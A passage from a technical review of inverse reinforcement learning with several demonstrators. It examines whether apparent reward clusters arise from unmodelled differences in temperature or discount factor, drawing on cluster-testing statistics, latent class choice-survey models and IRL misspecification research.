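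Hennig and Lin (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, clustered 80 snail species by which of 34 Aegean islands each lives on, after converting the records to points in four dimensions. BIC chose eight clusters. In data simulated from a single Gaussian, BIC typically worsened steadily as the number of clusters grew, which seemed to confirm that the eight were real. But a snail found on one island is more likely to live on neighbouring islands too, and this alone could make groups appear in the converted data. The single Gaussian ignores geography, so the difference between the real and simulated results is weak evidence for groups of species.

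### Simulating people who share one reward

The third test supplies the missing control. It simulates people who want the same thing but differ in how they act on it:

1. Fit a model with one shared reward function to the real recordings, but let temperature, discount factor or other parts of the behaviour model vary between demonstrators.
2. Simulate many datasets from it, with the same environments and amounts of data as the real recordings.
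3. Fit the standard mixture, with its shared temperature and discount factor, to each dataset in the same way as to the real data.
4. Compare the number of clusters, their sizes and their rewards with those in the real fit.

If refitting the mixture to the simulated datasets regularly produces the observed clusters, those clusters are not evidence that the demonstrators have different rewards. In the example above, refitting the standard mixture would again give two valuations of the far prize.

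The simulated people need to differ about as much as real people do. If the analyst estimates a separate discount factor for each person from 20 choices, the estimates will vary partly by chance, and simulating from them will exaggerate the true differences. Estimating the distribution of discount factors across the population and drawing each simulated person's discount factor from it is better.

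Hennig and Lin developed the closest published version of this test, though not for IRL. They simulate data from a model that has no clusters but reproduces as much of the real data's other structure as possible, such as correlations and dependence over time. They then compare how good a clustering looks on the real data and on the simulated data.

One of their cases, which resembles a set of trajectories, covers the methadone doses that 314 patients in Taiwan took over 180 days, grouped into six categories. Their model without clusters gave all patients the same probabilities of moving from one dose category to another. These probabilities differed between ordinary days and weekly prescription days, and between early and later prescriptions. Simulated patients therefore differed only because of chance, their starting doses and which days they missed.

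Hennig and Lin measured how stable the clusters were by repeatedly splitting the patients in half, clustering each half, and checking whether both results grouped the same pairs of patients. With five to ten clusters, one clustering method scored better on the real data than on most of the 500 simulated datasets. But across 2 to 20 clusters the p-value was 0.475, so the data gave no evidence of distinct types of patient. A common rule of thumb would have accepted two clusters because their stability was above 0.8, but the simulated patients could reach that level too.

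The result depends on how much structure the simulation includes. Hennig and Lin looked for social strata among 17,430 Americans, using income, savings, education and other variables. An earlier analysis had assumed that income and savings were normally distributed, and the real data clustered more strongly than every simulated dataset at every number of clusters above two. Hennig and Lin's simulations allowed other single-peaked shapes and a large group with no savings. The real data still clustered more strongly overall, with the smallest possible p-value, 1/501, but no longer at every number of clusters. Hennig and Lin concluded that the earlier analysis had somewhat overstated the strength of the clustering.

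They also had to decide whether the people without savings were a cluster, and decided they were not, reasoning that many people would spend everything they had even in a classless society. An analyst of demonstrators faces similar choices, such as whether a strong dislike of effort belongs to the reward function or the behaviour model. The data cannot settle such questions, so the analyst should decide them before seeing the result.

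A mismatch between the real and simulated clusters is harder to interpret than a match. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) argues that a significant result supports real clustering only if the model without clusters does about as well as any model without clusters could. For example, if the simulated people differ in patience but the real ones also have habits, the simulation may not reproduce clusters that habits created.

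A match doesn't prove that everyone has the same reward, either. Suppose the two groups value the far prize at 2 and 1.25, and everyone has γ = 0.9. If every choice involves a four-step delay, the one-reward model still reproduces both clusters, so we can't tell from such recordings which explanation is correct.

Recordings with several delays can distinguish real reward clusters from model error, but how clearly depends on how flexible the one-reward model is. If only patience can vary, a discount factor that matches the 1.25 group's 65% of far choices at a delay of one step gives about 2% at four steps, where the group's true figure is 29%. If temperature can vary too, the model can match both figures exactly, but it gives 19% at eight steps, where the true figure is 9%. Detecting this smaller difference takes more data. A more flexible behaviour model therefore protects better against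 spurious clusters but makes real ones harder to detect.

### When a rival's data pass the check

The posterior predictive null check of Moran and colleagues compares models without refitting them to every simulated dataset. It asks whether data simulated from a rival, model B, would pass a predictive check designed for model A. To do so, it compares two distributions:

PPN = D( p_A(d_A(x_rep)) ‖ p_B(d_A(x_rep)) )

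Here d_A is a test statistic based on model A, such as the negative log-likelihood of the data under A. The first distribution is of d_A's values on data simulated from A, and the second is of its values on data simulated from B. D measures how far apart they are. If the two distributions are close, the data could pass A's check even if it came from B.

Moran and colleagues demonstrate this by fitting mixtures with one, two, three and four components to points from a mixture of three Gaussians. They first checked each model on held-out data. The mixtures with three and four components passed, with p-values of 0.42 and 0.45. The mixtures with one and two components also passed, because when there are too few components, they can widen to cover all the points.

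Data simulated from the one- and two-component mixtures failed the null check for both three and four components. Data simulated from the three-component mixture passed the check for four components. Three components were therefore necessary, and the fourth added nothing that the statistic could detect.

Because the candidates in this example include the true model, the simplest adequate mixture is also the right one. With demonstrators, the true model may not be a mixture of rewards, so the candidates should include one with a single reward function and a richer behaviour model. If each model's data pass the other's check, the recordings cannot distinguish the two models on that statistic. If both fail, Moran and colleagues conclude that each model captures something the other misses, which might mean that demonstrators differ in both rewards and patience.

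To avoid refitting, they divide the data into three parts. They simulate from a fit to the first part, use a fit to the second to define the test statistic, and keep the third for the held-out check. Each model then needs only two fits, no matter how many datasets the analyst simulates. But with ten mice, each part would contain only three or four animals.

### Matching clusters and counting the cost

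All three refitting tests require matching clusters between fits, because the cluster numbering is arbitrary. If the simulation keeps the same demonstrators, the analyst can count how many members each old cluster shares with each new one and choose the pairing with the largest total overlap. The full table of these counts is more informative than a single agreement score. In the Reacher case, the table would show that each target had split neatly in two, which can't be seen from the score of 0.63.

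If the simulated demonstrators are new people, the analyst has to match clusters by their rewards. Comparing the reward weights directly can mislead, since different weights can produce the same behaviour. A better measure, from the highway experiment, is how much value someone with one cluster's reward loses by acting on the other's. If the loss is small in both directions, the two clusters describe nearly the same goals.

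The computing time is mostly the time for one fit multiplied by the number of simulations. CoMI-IRL took about 30 minutes to fit the Reacher data on a 2020 laptop, so 500 refits would take more than ten days. The bootstrap test needs two fits per dataset, one with K clusters and one with K + 1. Hennig and Lin's methadone analysis required 950,000 clusterings for one of their three methods, which was feasible only because each was quick. The simulations are independent, so the analyst can run them in parallel.

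Saving time on the simulated fits can bias the comparison with the real data. In the *Mario Bros* test, Choi and Kim restarted Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' algorithm 100 times to avoid poor solutions. If an analyst uses 100 restarts on the real data but only five on each simulated dataset, the simulated fits will more often miss a good extra cluster, and the real gain will look more unusual than it is. Starting each simulated fit from the known clusters also saves time, but it makes recovery look easier than it was on the real data.

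Running fewer simulations is safer when testing whether one shared reward can regularly produce the observed clusters. If it produces them in 20 out of 20 simulated datasets, the analyst can be 95% confident that it would produce them at least 86% of the time.

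## Choice surveys: noisy respondents reported as a separate preference group

A mixture model that uses one temperature for everybody can misclassify careful people as people with stronger preferences. Researchers who analyse choice surveys have argued over the same problem since at least the late 1990s, and their models have the same mathematical form as the Boltzmann model.

### Why noise and indifference look the same

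The long-run value of an action under a reward function r satisfies the equation

Q*(s, a; r) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′; r),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Now multiply both sides by a positive number c. The immediate reward becomes cr(s, a). The maximum also grows by the factor c, because the best action remains the best when every value grows in the same proportion. So cQ* satisfies the equation for the reward function cr. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, which gives

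Q*(s, a; cr) = cQ*(s, a; r) for any c > 0.

The Boltzmann model depends only on ηQ*, so only the product of η and the reward affects the likelihood. A demonstrator with η = 3 and reward r behaves the same in every state as one with η = 1 and reward 3r. This problem is worse than the one with patience, which varying the delay can solve. If η and the reward weights stay fixed, changing the environment cannot distinguish a noisy demonstrator from one who cares less about everything.

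Suppose two actions differ in value by 1 for everybody. Half the demonstrators have η = 1 and choose the better action 73% of the time. The other half have η = 3 and choose it 95% of the time. A mixture with η fixed at 1 can still fit the second group perfectly by assigning it a value difference of 3, and an analyst might conclude that these people care three times as much about the choice.

Twenty trajectories are enough to favor this split. A single cluster predicts that everyone chooses the better action 84% of the time. Using each group's correct percentage instead improves the log-likelihood by about 0.05 per decision, or 2 units for a 40-step trajectory. Not knowing who belongs to which group reduces this gain by at most 0.69 units per trajectory, leaving at least 1.3. Over 20 trajectories the gain is at least 26 units, while the approximate penalty for an extra cluster with six reward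 features is about 10.

### The noisy class in choice surveys

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options with different attributes, such as insurance plans with different premiums and levels of cover. In the usual model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(λβ·x), where x lists the option's attributes, β holds the respondent's weights for them, and λ is the scale. Here β corresponds to the reward weights and λ to η. Survey researchers call differences in β "taste differences" and differences in λ "scale differences". A standard latent class model sorts respondents into classes with different weights and fixes λ at 1 for every class.

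According to *Does Controlling for Scale Heterogeneity Better Explain Respondents' Preference Segmentation* (Karim, Craig and Poteet, 2021), such models often produce unreasonable classes with high variance and disordered coefficients. Disordered coefficients might imply, for instance, that people prefer a high premium to a medium one. Careless respondents can produce this result because their estimated coefficients are all close to zero, so small errors can reverse the order.

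Karim and colleagues studied the health insurance choices of single employees in the United States. They let respondents differ in scale as well as taste, and used signs of random answering to identify the scale classes, including how long people took to finish and what time of day they answered. Socioeconomic characteristics helped to explain the taste classes. After this adjustment they found four:

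- Two classes were highly sensitive to premiums and came mostly from the low-income group. The one with better-educated members also preferred better cover.
- A third class was highly sensitive to the quality of the plan. Its members had higher socioeconomic status and rated their own health as worse.
- The last class, which they called "stayers", responded to neither premiums nor quality.

Completion time is useful because it is recorded separately from the choices, but it is an imperfect measure of care. People who rush through a survey late at night may also have different jobs and want different insurance. The stayers are also hard to interpret, because careless respondents in a standard model would look roughly like a class that ignores both main attributes. The name suggests a consistent habit of keeping the same plan, but some stayers may be careless respondents whom the timing data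 missed.

### How the scale-adjusted model works

Jay Magidson and Jeroen Vermunt proposed the scale-adjusted latent class model in the mid-2000s. Burke, Burton and colleagues (2010), in *The Scale-Adjusted Latent Class Model*, explain it and apply it to museum visits. Each respondent belongs to a preference class q, which determines the weights, and to a scale class d, which determines how consistently the respondent follows them. The probability of choosing option i is

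P(i | q, d) = exp(λ_d β_q·x_i) / Σ exp(λ_d β_q·x_j), where the sum runs over all the options j.

One of the λ values has to equal 1, because only their ratios affect the choices. The model also estimates how characteristics such as age or income change a person's probability of belonging to each class.

Burke and colleagues surveyed 3,685 museum visitors in Australia. Each saw eight pairs of imaginary museums that varied in 26 attributes, including entry price, tours and opening hours. The model with three preference classes and two scale classes had the best (lowest) BIC, at 38,288, against 39,711 with two preference classes and 38,453 with four. The less consistent scale class had λ = 0.186 and held about 27% of respondents. If one museum is better by 2 units of utility, a person with λ = 1 chooses it 88% of the time and a person with λ = 0.186 only 59%. Younger visitors were more likely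 to be inconsistent.

A healthcare survey shows what the adjustment does to the number of classes. Respondents repeatedly chose the most and least important of seven or eight principles for healthcare reform, from a list of 15 that included equity and value for money. Magidson (2018), in *An improved latent class (LC) paradigm to obtain meaningful segments*, compared standard models with models that had three scale classes:

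| Preference classes | BIC, standard model | BIC, scale-adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,566 | 22,166 |
| 2 | 21,784 | 21,321 |
| 3 | 21,405 | 20,974 |
| 4 | 21,100 | 20,731 |
| 5 | 20,864 | 20,604 |
| 6 | 20,716 | 20,485 |

In the standard model with four classes, the largest class held 39% of respondents and had very small weights, with a standard deviation of 0.35 compared with 1.09 to 1.37 in the other classes. Magidson interpreted it as a class of uncertain people. Fixing all its weights at zero, so that its members choose completely at random, improved BIC slightly, from 21,099.5 to 21,091.0. But this restriction removed 14 parameters and lowered the log-likelihood by 33. A drop that large would occur about once in 100 million times if the members chose at random, so they did have some preferences, though their choices were very noisy.

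The scale-adjusted model with three preference classes has no separate class for uncertain people. It assigns 31% of respondents to the least consistent scale class, whose weights are about 0.14 times those of the most consistent one, and spreads them over the three preference classes. Respondents in one preference class put value for money first, those in another put people and families first, and those in the third put quality and equity first. These classes roughly match three segments that the health economist Terry Flynn had described earlier.

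In the standard model, the correlations between the noisy class's weights and those of the other three classes are 0.45, 0.06 and 0.61, so the noisy class is not just a weaker version of one of the others. We would expect this if it combined noisy people from several preference groups.

Adjusting for scale did not settle the number of classes, however. BIC kept falling up to six preference classes in both models, although the model that allowed for scale needed between one and two fewer classes to reach a given BIC. Magidson chose three because the improvements in fit became smaller after that, a fourth class looked redundant, and three matched Flynn's segments. But the improvements shrank only gradually, from 213 units of log-likelihood for the third class to 162 for the fourth and 103 for the fifth. Temperature therefore explains only some of the extra classes in this survey. The rest may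 reflect finer differences in taste or other errors in the model.

A question with an obviously correct answer gives a more direct sign of carelessness than timing does. Karim, Craig and Groothuis-Oudshoorn (2022), in *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, asked 380 Dutch adults to compare descriptions of health problems. In one pair, one state was clearly better than the other, and 72 people chose the worse one. The researchers used this failure as one of several predictors of scale class. They also found what they called a "garbage class", mostly young men, whose choices ignored all the health attributes. The evidence for a separate low-scale group was weak (p = 0.123), and because the sample was small, they allowed only two preference classes and two scale classes.

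### Can anyone separate scale from taste?

Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that fitting differences in both scale and weights does not separate the two. An analyst can infer only the product of a person's scale and weights from that person's choices. If a model gives scale and weights their own distributions across the population, how it divides the variation between them depends on the distribution shapes the analyst assumed.

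They demonstrate this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between travel routes that differed only in time and cost. The table shows the log-likelihood with and without a random scale that multiplies the weights on time and cost. The scale followed a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm was normally distributed.

| Assumed weights for time and cost | Without random scale | With random scale | Gain |
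|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | −11,378.7 | −10,257.3 | 1,121.4 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

One extra parameter yields a gain of 307 units with normal weights but only 2.8 with lognormal weights, so someone who tried only normal weights could mistake the gain for evidence that people differ in scale. The product of two lognormal variables is lognormal, so the random scale adds nothing that the lognormal weights could not already represent, and Hess and Rose attribute the remaining 2.8 units to simulation error. The large gain in the second row therefore came from a more flexible distribution, whatever made people differ, and respondents may still have varied in consistency.

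Attributing too much to scale can also distort the conclusions. When Hess and Rose allowed people to differ only in scale, the estimated value of travel time fell from 37.91 to 8.65 kroner an hour.

On the other side, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, compared models on ten sets of survey choices, on subjects from medical tests to pizza delivery. In all ten, a model with scale differences had a better BIC than one with normally distributed weights. They argue that such models better capture people who choose almost at random and people who almost always follow one attribute. But they too acknowledge that choice data can't distinguish a difference in noise from scaling all of a person's weights up or down together. Their results are good evidence that normal distributions fit badly, but weaker evidence about the cause, for the reason shown by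 Hess and Rose's lognormal example.

*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) applies the objection to the scale-adjusted latent class model. Three preference classes and three scale classes make nine combinations, so the model is a nine-class model in which some classes must have proportional weights. A standard model with nine free classes could fit at least as well. The estimated scale also reflects anything else that makes weights rise and fall together within a class. For example, some people may like both rebates and cheap financing more than others do, without choosing any more consistently.

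The critics are right about what causes the differences between classes, but an analyst can still learn from the pattern of those differences. If two classes trade one attribute against another at different rates, scale alone can't explain the difference. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) illustrates this with travel costs. Dividing the weight for time by the weight for cost gives the value of time in money, and the scale cancels out. If all classes have the same values in money, their weights must be proportional, so the classes differ only in scale.

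To go further, the analyst needs information or a restriction from outside the choices. Hess and Rose suggest measuring things that could explain the noise, or adding a second part to the model that links the scale to other evidence, such as respondents' engagement with the survey. They still advise caution. One reason, which Hess and Train explain, is that if a characteristic such as age predicts the scale, its estimated effect can also include differences in taste that go with age.

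The alternative is to assume that one attribute matters equally to everyone. If a krone were worth the same to every traveller, a larger cost weight could only mean less noise. This is often doubtful, since richer people may care less about money. Hess also shows that lowering the weight on cost implies the same monetary values as raising the weights on everything else, and that the two can be told apart only by assuming that everyone is equally noisy.

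### A sensitivity analysis for temperature

Refitting a mixture model of demonstrators over a grid of values for the shared η is a weaker check than it seems, because the reward weights can shrink or grow to offset any change in η. Clusters that differ only in temperature can therefore appear at every value on the grid.

Changing η affects how well the weights suit the prior. Suppose the prior limits each weight to between −1 and 1, and the analyst uses one weight for each of two immediate rewards, so the rewards can differ by at most 2. At η = 1, the model predicts that a demonstrator in any cluster will choose the better option at most 88% of the time, so a demonstrator who does so 95% of the time fits badly. At η = 3, the limit is above 99%. If a cluster appears at only some values of η, it probably depends on how large a reward the prior allows, which is useful to know but is a different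 problem.

Letting η vary between demonstrators tests the doubtful assumption directly:

1. Rescale each cluster's reward weights to a fixed length, for instance by making their squares add up to 1. Clusters can then differ only in their relative rewards.
2. Give each demonstrator i a personal η_i, and assume that log η_i follows a normal distribution across the population. Estimate the mean and variance of that distribution from the data.
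3. Refit the mixture, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(η_i Q*(s, a; r_k)) for a demonstrator in cluster k.
4. Count how many members of each original cluster end up in each new one.

The population distribution in step 2 prevents extreme estimates. In the earlier example, a person with η = 3 has about a 14% chance of making no mistakes in 40 decisions, and without the distribution, the best estimate of that person's η would then be infinite. Varying η adds little computing time because the analyst can calculate Q* once for each reward function and multiply it by each η_i.

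Temperature may also change during a recording. In the Dutch survey, choices became more consistent up to about the fourteenth task and less consistent after that. Allowing for the order and type of task lowered BIC from 64,458 to 62,792. The analyst may therefore need to let η depend on the step as well as the person.

If two original clusters merge after the refit, a difference in temperature is enough to explain why they were separate. The members of a vague cluster may instead spread across several others, as in the healthcare survey. Clusters that remain separate need another explanation, which may be a real difference in reward or a different error in the behaviour model.

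### Testing whether two reward vectors are proportional

For a particular pair of clusters, the analyst can adapt a procedure that Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, use to compare two groups of survey respondents. It fits three versions of the model to both groups:

- The groups share the same weights and the same scale.
- The groups share the same weights up to a positive factor, so that r₂ = cr₁.
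- Each group has its own weights.

If the first version fits much worse than the third but the second does not, the groups differ in scale, with no clear sign that their relative weights differ. The test statistic for proportionality is twice the gap in log-likelihood between the third version and the second. If the weights are proportional, the groups were chosen in advance and the sample is large, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with D − 1 degrees of freedom, where D is the number of weights that the behaviour can identify.

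Choi and Kim's driving simulator has six features, but D is four because adding the same amount to all three lane weights, or to both speed weights, doesn't change the driver's behavior. The test therefore has three degrees of freedom, and a statistic above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level. If D is one, as in the example with two actions, there is nothing to test because any two positive numbers are proportional.

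With the chi-squared threshold, the test will probably reject proportionality too often, because the mixture formed the reward clusters from the same recordings, partly based on differences between them, rather than using groups chosen in advance. A safer threshold comes from the earlier test with simulated people who share one reward and differ only in η.

Passing the test can also mislead, because, as Davis and colleagues warn, people who choose at random can appear to have the same preferences as everyone else. Their weights are close to zero, and so is any set of weights multiplied by a factor c close to zero. In a survey about protecting birds, they separated 68 people who seemed to have answered at random from 250 others to see whether an analyst would wrongly treat the two groups as sharing preferences. They recommend reporting each group's scale and its rescaled weights. For demonstrators,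 the analyst should also check whether c is clearly above zero. If it isn't, the recordings provide almost no evidence of what that group wants.

Even a large and precisely estimated c could reflect either noisier choices or a real difference in how much people care. A real difference looks like noise only if it scales every weight in the reward function by the same factor. For example, if two mice give water weights of 3 and 1 but both give effort a weight of −1, their weights are (3, −1) and (1, −1). These are not proportional, so the mice stay in separate clusters. But if a player finds a whole game dull and cares half as much about winning, losing and effort, all the weights are halved and the player looks noisy.

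Other evidence may help in that case, such as whether the player makes fewer mistakes when given more time. The answer doesn't affect predictions of behaviour in the same conditions, but it matters a great deal to someone who adds up the fitted rewards to choose a policy for everybody. In the first example, each careful person would count three times as much as each noisy one, even if they all want the same thing equally strongly.

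## Experts who share a reward but plan over different horizons

Differences in patience are easier to detect than differences in temperature, because their effect changes with the delay. In the earlier example, an immediate prize is worth 1 and a later one is worth 2. If the delay is now five steps, the later prize is worth 2 × 0.59 = 1.18 to people with γ = 0.9, who wait, and 2 × 0.33 = 0.66 to people with γ = 0.8, who don't. A mixture with γ fixed at 0.9 fits the second group by assigning the later prize a reward of about 1.11. The table shows what the later prize is then worth at other delays.

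| Delay in steps | Patient people (γ = 0.9, prize 2) | Impatient people (γ = 0.8, prize 2) | False cluster (γ = 0.9, prize 1.11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

With a two-step delay, the model predicts that members of the false cluster will take the immediate prize, because the model's value for the later prize is 0.90 and the immediate prize is worth 1. The real people wait, because the later prize is worth 1.28 to them.

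Oddly, this test works better if people make mistakes. An impatient person who never made one would wait for up to three steps and take the immediate prize at any longer delay. A model with γ = 0.9 and a later prize worth 1.45 makes exactly the same choices. Noisy choices reveal more because the share of people who wait falls gradually. Under the Boltzmann model, the log odds of waiting at delay d are L(d) = η(vγ^d − 1), where v is the value of the later prize. That leaves three unknowns, so the analyst needs at least three delays. With delays of one, three and five steps,

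(L(3) − L(5)) / (L(1) − L(3)) = γ²,

because the temperature and the prize values cancel. Impatient people with η = 5 wait 95%, 53% and 15% of the time at these delays. The ratio is 0.64, which gives the correct γ of 0.8.

### A reward function that hides the wrong discount factor

The calculation above assumes that the later prize has the same value at every delay and that the steps towards it cost nothing. If the reward function can give every state its own value, it can hide a wrong discount factor completely. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, use this fact in a proof. If a demonstrator has reward r* and discount factor γ*, and the analyst assumes γ instead, the reward function that hides the error is

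r′(s) = r*(s) + (γ* − γ)V*(s),

where V*(s) is the true long-run value of being in state s. Moving to s is really worth r*(s) + γ*V*(s), the reward there plus the discounted value of what follows. Under the analyst's model it is worth r′(s) + γV*(s), which comes to the same total. All the action probabilities therefore stay the same.

In the five-step example, this formula adds a small penalty to each of the five states on the way to the later prize, rising from 0.08 to 0.20. The analyst would wrongly conclude that impatient people dislike the walk. Starting people at different points along the same path would not expose the error, because r′ reproduces their choices from every point. Moving the prize could expose it, because the penalties are tied to particular states.

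Economists encounter this problem in dynamic discrete choice models, their counterpart of IRL. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, explain that for any discount factor below 1, some set of immediate rewards fits the choices exactly. That set is unique once the analyst fixes the reward of one reference option, often at zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) recommends using knowledge of the setting to choose this restriction. The choice can change the model's predictions in new conditions.

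To learn the discount factor, the analyst has to assume that something changes the future without changing the present. For example, if a rule will raise only a firm's future costs, the firm's response today depends on how much it cares about the future. Abbring and Daljord turn each such assumption into an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. The equation can have several solutions, though only finitely many if values close to 1 are ruled out, so one comparison may leave two or three candidates for γ. They also report an earlier result that every discount factor remains possible if the analyst doesn't know the distribution of the noise in people's choices. The calculation with three delays likewise depends on the Boltzmann model describing that noise correctly.

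Another approach uses the last decision before a task ends. That decision has no future consequences, so it reveals the immediate rewards, and the decision before it then reveals the discount factor. In an IRL experiment, this would require demonstrators who know when the session will end.

### How far a wrong discount factor can mislead

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that, under the standard behaviour models, assuming the wrong discount factor can produce a reward function that favours different behaviour from the true one, even with unlimited data. This holds in any environment where actions affect what happens next. By contrast, a wrong temperature in the Boltzmann model leaves the ranking of all possible policies unchanged, although it can still create clusters when people differ in temperature.

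In the 2023 result, even a slight difference in the best behaviour counted as a failure. Skalse and Abate suggested that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a similar reward function. They then examined this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of 0.5 or more.

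A version of their three-state example explains why. Someone at A can go to C directly or through B. Adding 90 to the reward for moving from A to B and subtracting 100 from the reward for moving from B to C doesn't change behaviour at γ = 0.9, whatever the original rewards, because 0.9 × 100 = 90 and the changes cancel. At γ = 0.89, the same changes add 1 to the value of the route through B, which may be enough to make it the better route. Two reward functions that are equivalent at one discount factor can therefore lead to different behaviour at another. Adding 900 and subtracting 1,000 would increase the gain at γ = 0.89 to 10, so if rewards can be of any size, even a tiny error in γ can matter a great deal.

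This worst case requires large rewards that nearly cancel. Most IRL studies limit the size of the weights or use only a few features, which rules out many such cases. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem, for instance if only one transition has any reward. The formula for r′ is a better guide to ordinary cases. The distortion is the error in γ multiplied by the long-run value, so an error of 0.01 does little harm if values differ by two or three units across states, but much more if they differ by hundreds. Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments in which a more accurate behaviour model reduced the error in the inferred reward.

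When demonstrators have different discount factors, assuming the same one for all of them distorts their inferred rewards differently. A shared γ of 0.9 adds nothing to the inferred reward of someone whose true γ is 0.9, but it adds −0.1 × V*(s) to that of someone whose true γ is 0.8.

### Fitting one reward and several discount factors

Unlike a reward mixture, Yao and colleagues' model assumes that all the expert demonstrators share one reward function but have individual discount factors, which the algorithm must infer. Their example is intensive care teams that differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators, perhaps because some put more weight on immediate changes in a patient's condition.

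One of the two algorithms, MPLP-IRL, is for experts who always choose the best action. It extends an older linear programming method that computes how much better the expert's action is than the best alternative in each state. The older method then finds the reward function that maximizes the sum of these margins, with a penalty for large rewards.

The obvious extension adds up the margins of all the experts and lets their discount factors vary, but it can give degenerate solutions. The constraints allow margins of zero, so the total can be high when one expert has large margins and the others are indifferent between actions. In one test with three experts, this version inferred discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, giving the same discount factor to two experts who behaved differently. It also found no reward in two states that had one. MPLP-IRL avoids this by maximising the smallest margin instead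 of the total, counting only the states and actions where the expert's choice can be strictly better.

The other algorithm, MPMCE-IRL, is for noisy experts and uses the maximum causal entropy model, which resembles the Boltzmann model but also gives demonstrators a bonus for keeping their actions random. If the discount factor is known, analysts can fit this model by maximum likelihood. Yao and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail when the discount factors are unknown, because the solution with the highest likelihood may not reproduce the experts' behaviour. Their likelihood multiplies the contribution of step t by γ^t, so changing γ also changes how much each step counts. A likelihood that counts all steps equally, like the one in Choi and Kim's mixture, does not have this flaw. MPMCE-IRL instead searches for discount factors and a shared reward that reproduce how often each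 expert visits each state, and ranks solutions with more random behaviour higher.

The experiments used three simulated tasks with three experts each:

- In the toy task, an expert can go straight for a prize of 10, with a 95% chance of reaching it at each attempt. Or the expert can first try for a prize of 6, with a 90% chance, or 7, with a 60% chance, and collect the 10 afterwards. Without noise, going straight for the 10 is best if γ is below about 0.43, and trying for the 7 is best above about 0.88.
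- In the big-small task, an expert on a grid chooses between a reward of 2 in one corner and a reward of 20 in another, and each step costs 2.
- In the cliff task, the reward is 20, falling off the cliff costs 10, and one move in ten goes in an unintended direction.

Yao and colleagues tested how well the inferred rewards carry over by creating 100 random variations of each task, with new discount factors. They computed the share of the true value that someone would lose by acting on the inferred reward.

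| Task | True discount factors, noisy experts | Inferred by MPMCE-IRL | Value lost, MPMCE-IRL | Value lost, MPLP-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.30, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.009 |
| Big-small | 0.10, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| Cliff | 0, 0.20, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper also gives the lowest true value in the big-small task as 0. The naive extension lost 0.213 on the toy task, so MPLP-IRL was a large improvement.

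Both algorithms ranked the experts correctly by patience in every task, but their estimates of the discount factors were often wrong. MPMCE-IRL's estimates were too high in every case except the expert with γ = 0 in the cliff task. This is probably because the algorithm favours randomness, which leads to high discount factors, and only has to match the experts' behaviour approximately. An analyst can therefore conclude that an expert with an estimate of 0.82 is more patient than one with an estimate of 0.53, but not that the first expert's true discount factor is close to 0.82.

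The experiments were also easier than a real study would be. The algorithms received each expert's complete policy, labelled by expert, instead of a limited number of recordings. In every task the experts shared one reward function, so the results don't show what happens when experts have different rewards.

### When the data determine both

Yao and colleagues write the problem for noisy experts as a set of linear equations. With K experts, |S| states and |A| actions, there are K|A||S| equations and (K + 1)|S| unknowns, which are the shared reward in each state and each expert's long-run value there. Each added expert brings more equations than unknowns, which tightens the constraints. The researchers tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three experts, a shared reward fitted the behaviour exactly only at the true discount factors in all three tasks.

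With two experts in the toy task, every pair of different discount factors had a reward function that fitted perfectly. About 40% of these reward functions lost more than half the true value in new environments. A perfect fit was therefore no evidence that the discount factors or the reward were right.

The formula for r′ helps explain these results. To compensate for a wrong discount factor, the reward must change by (γ* − γ)V*(s), and V* is different for each expert. A single shared reward can do this for two experts only if both need the same change, apart from a constant. That is unlikely in an environment with many real choices, but the toy task has a real choice only in the starting state.

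Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for when an environment offers enough choices to recover two experts' shared reward up to a constant. They assume the experts' discount factors are known and different. The condition is that the differences between each pair of actions' transition matrices, stacked into one matrix, have rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The toy task has four states, so it would need a rank of 3, but with three actions and only one real choice its rank is at most 2.

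Rolland and colleagues also show that this fails if the state includes something that develops on its own, such as the weather or a stock price. Then no number of experts is enough to determine an unrestricted reward. Limiting the reward to a few features can help if they are the right ones.

The finding that only the true discount factors work with three experts is also limited, because the search looked only for exact solutions on a grid. It could miss solutions between grid points and solutions that fit almost perfectly. With real recordings, an almost perfect fit is the best one can expect, and MPMCE-IRL accepted a discount factor of 0.82 for an expert whose true value was 0.50.

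### Comparing the two explanations on the same recordings

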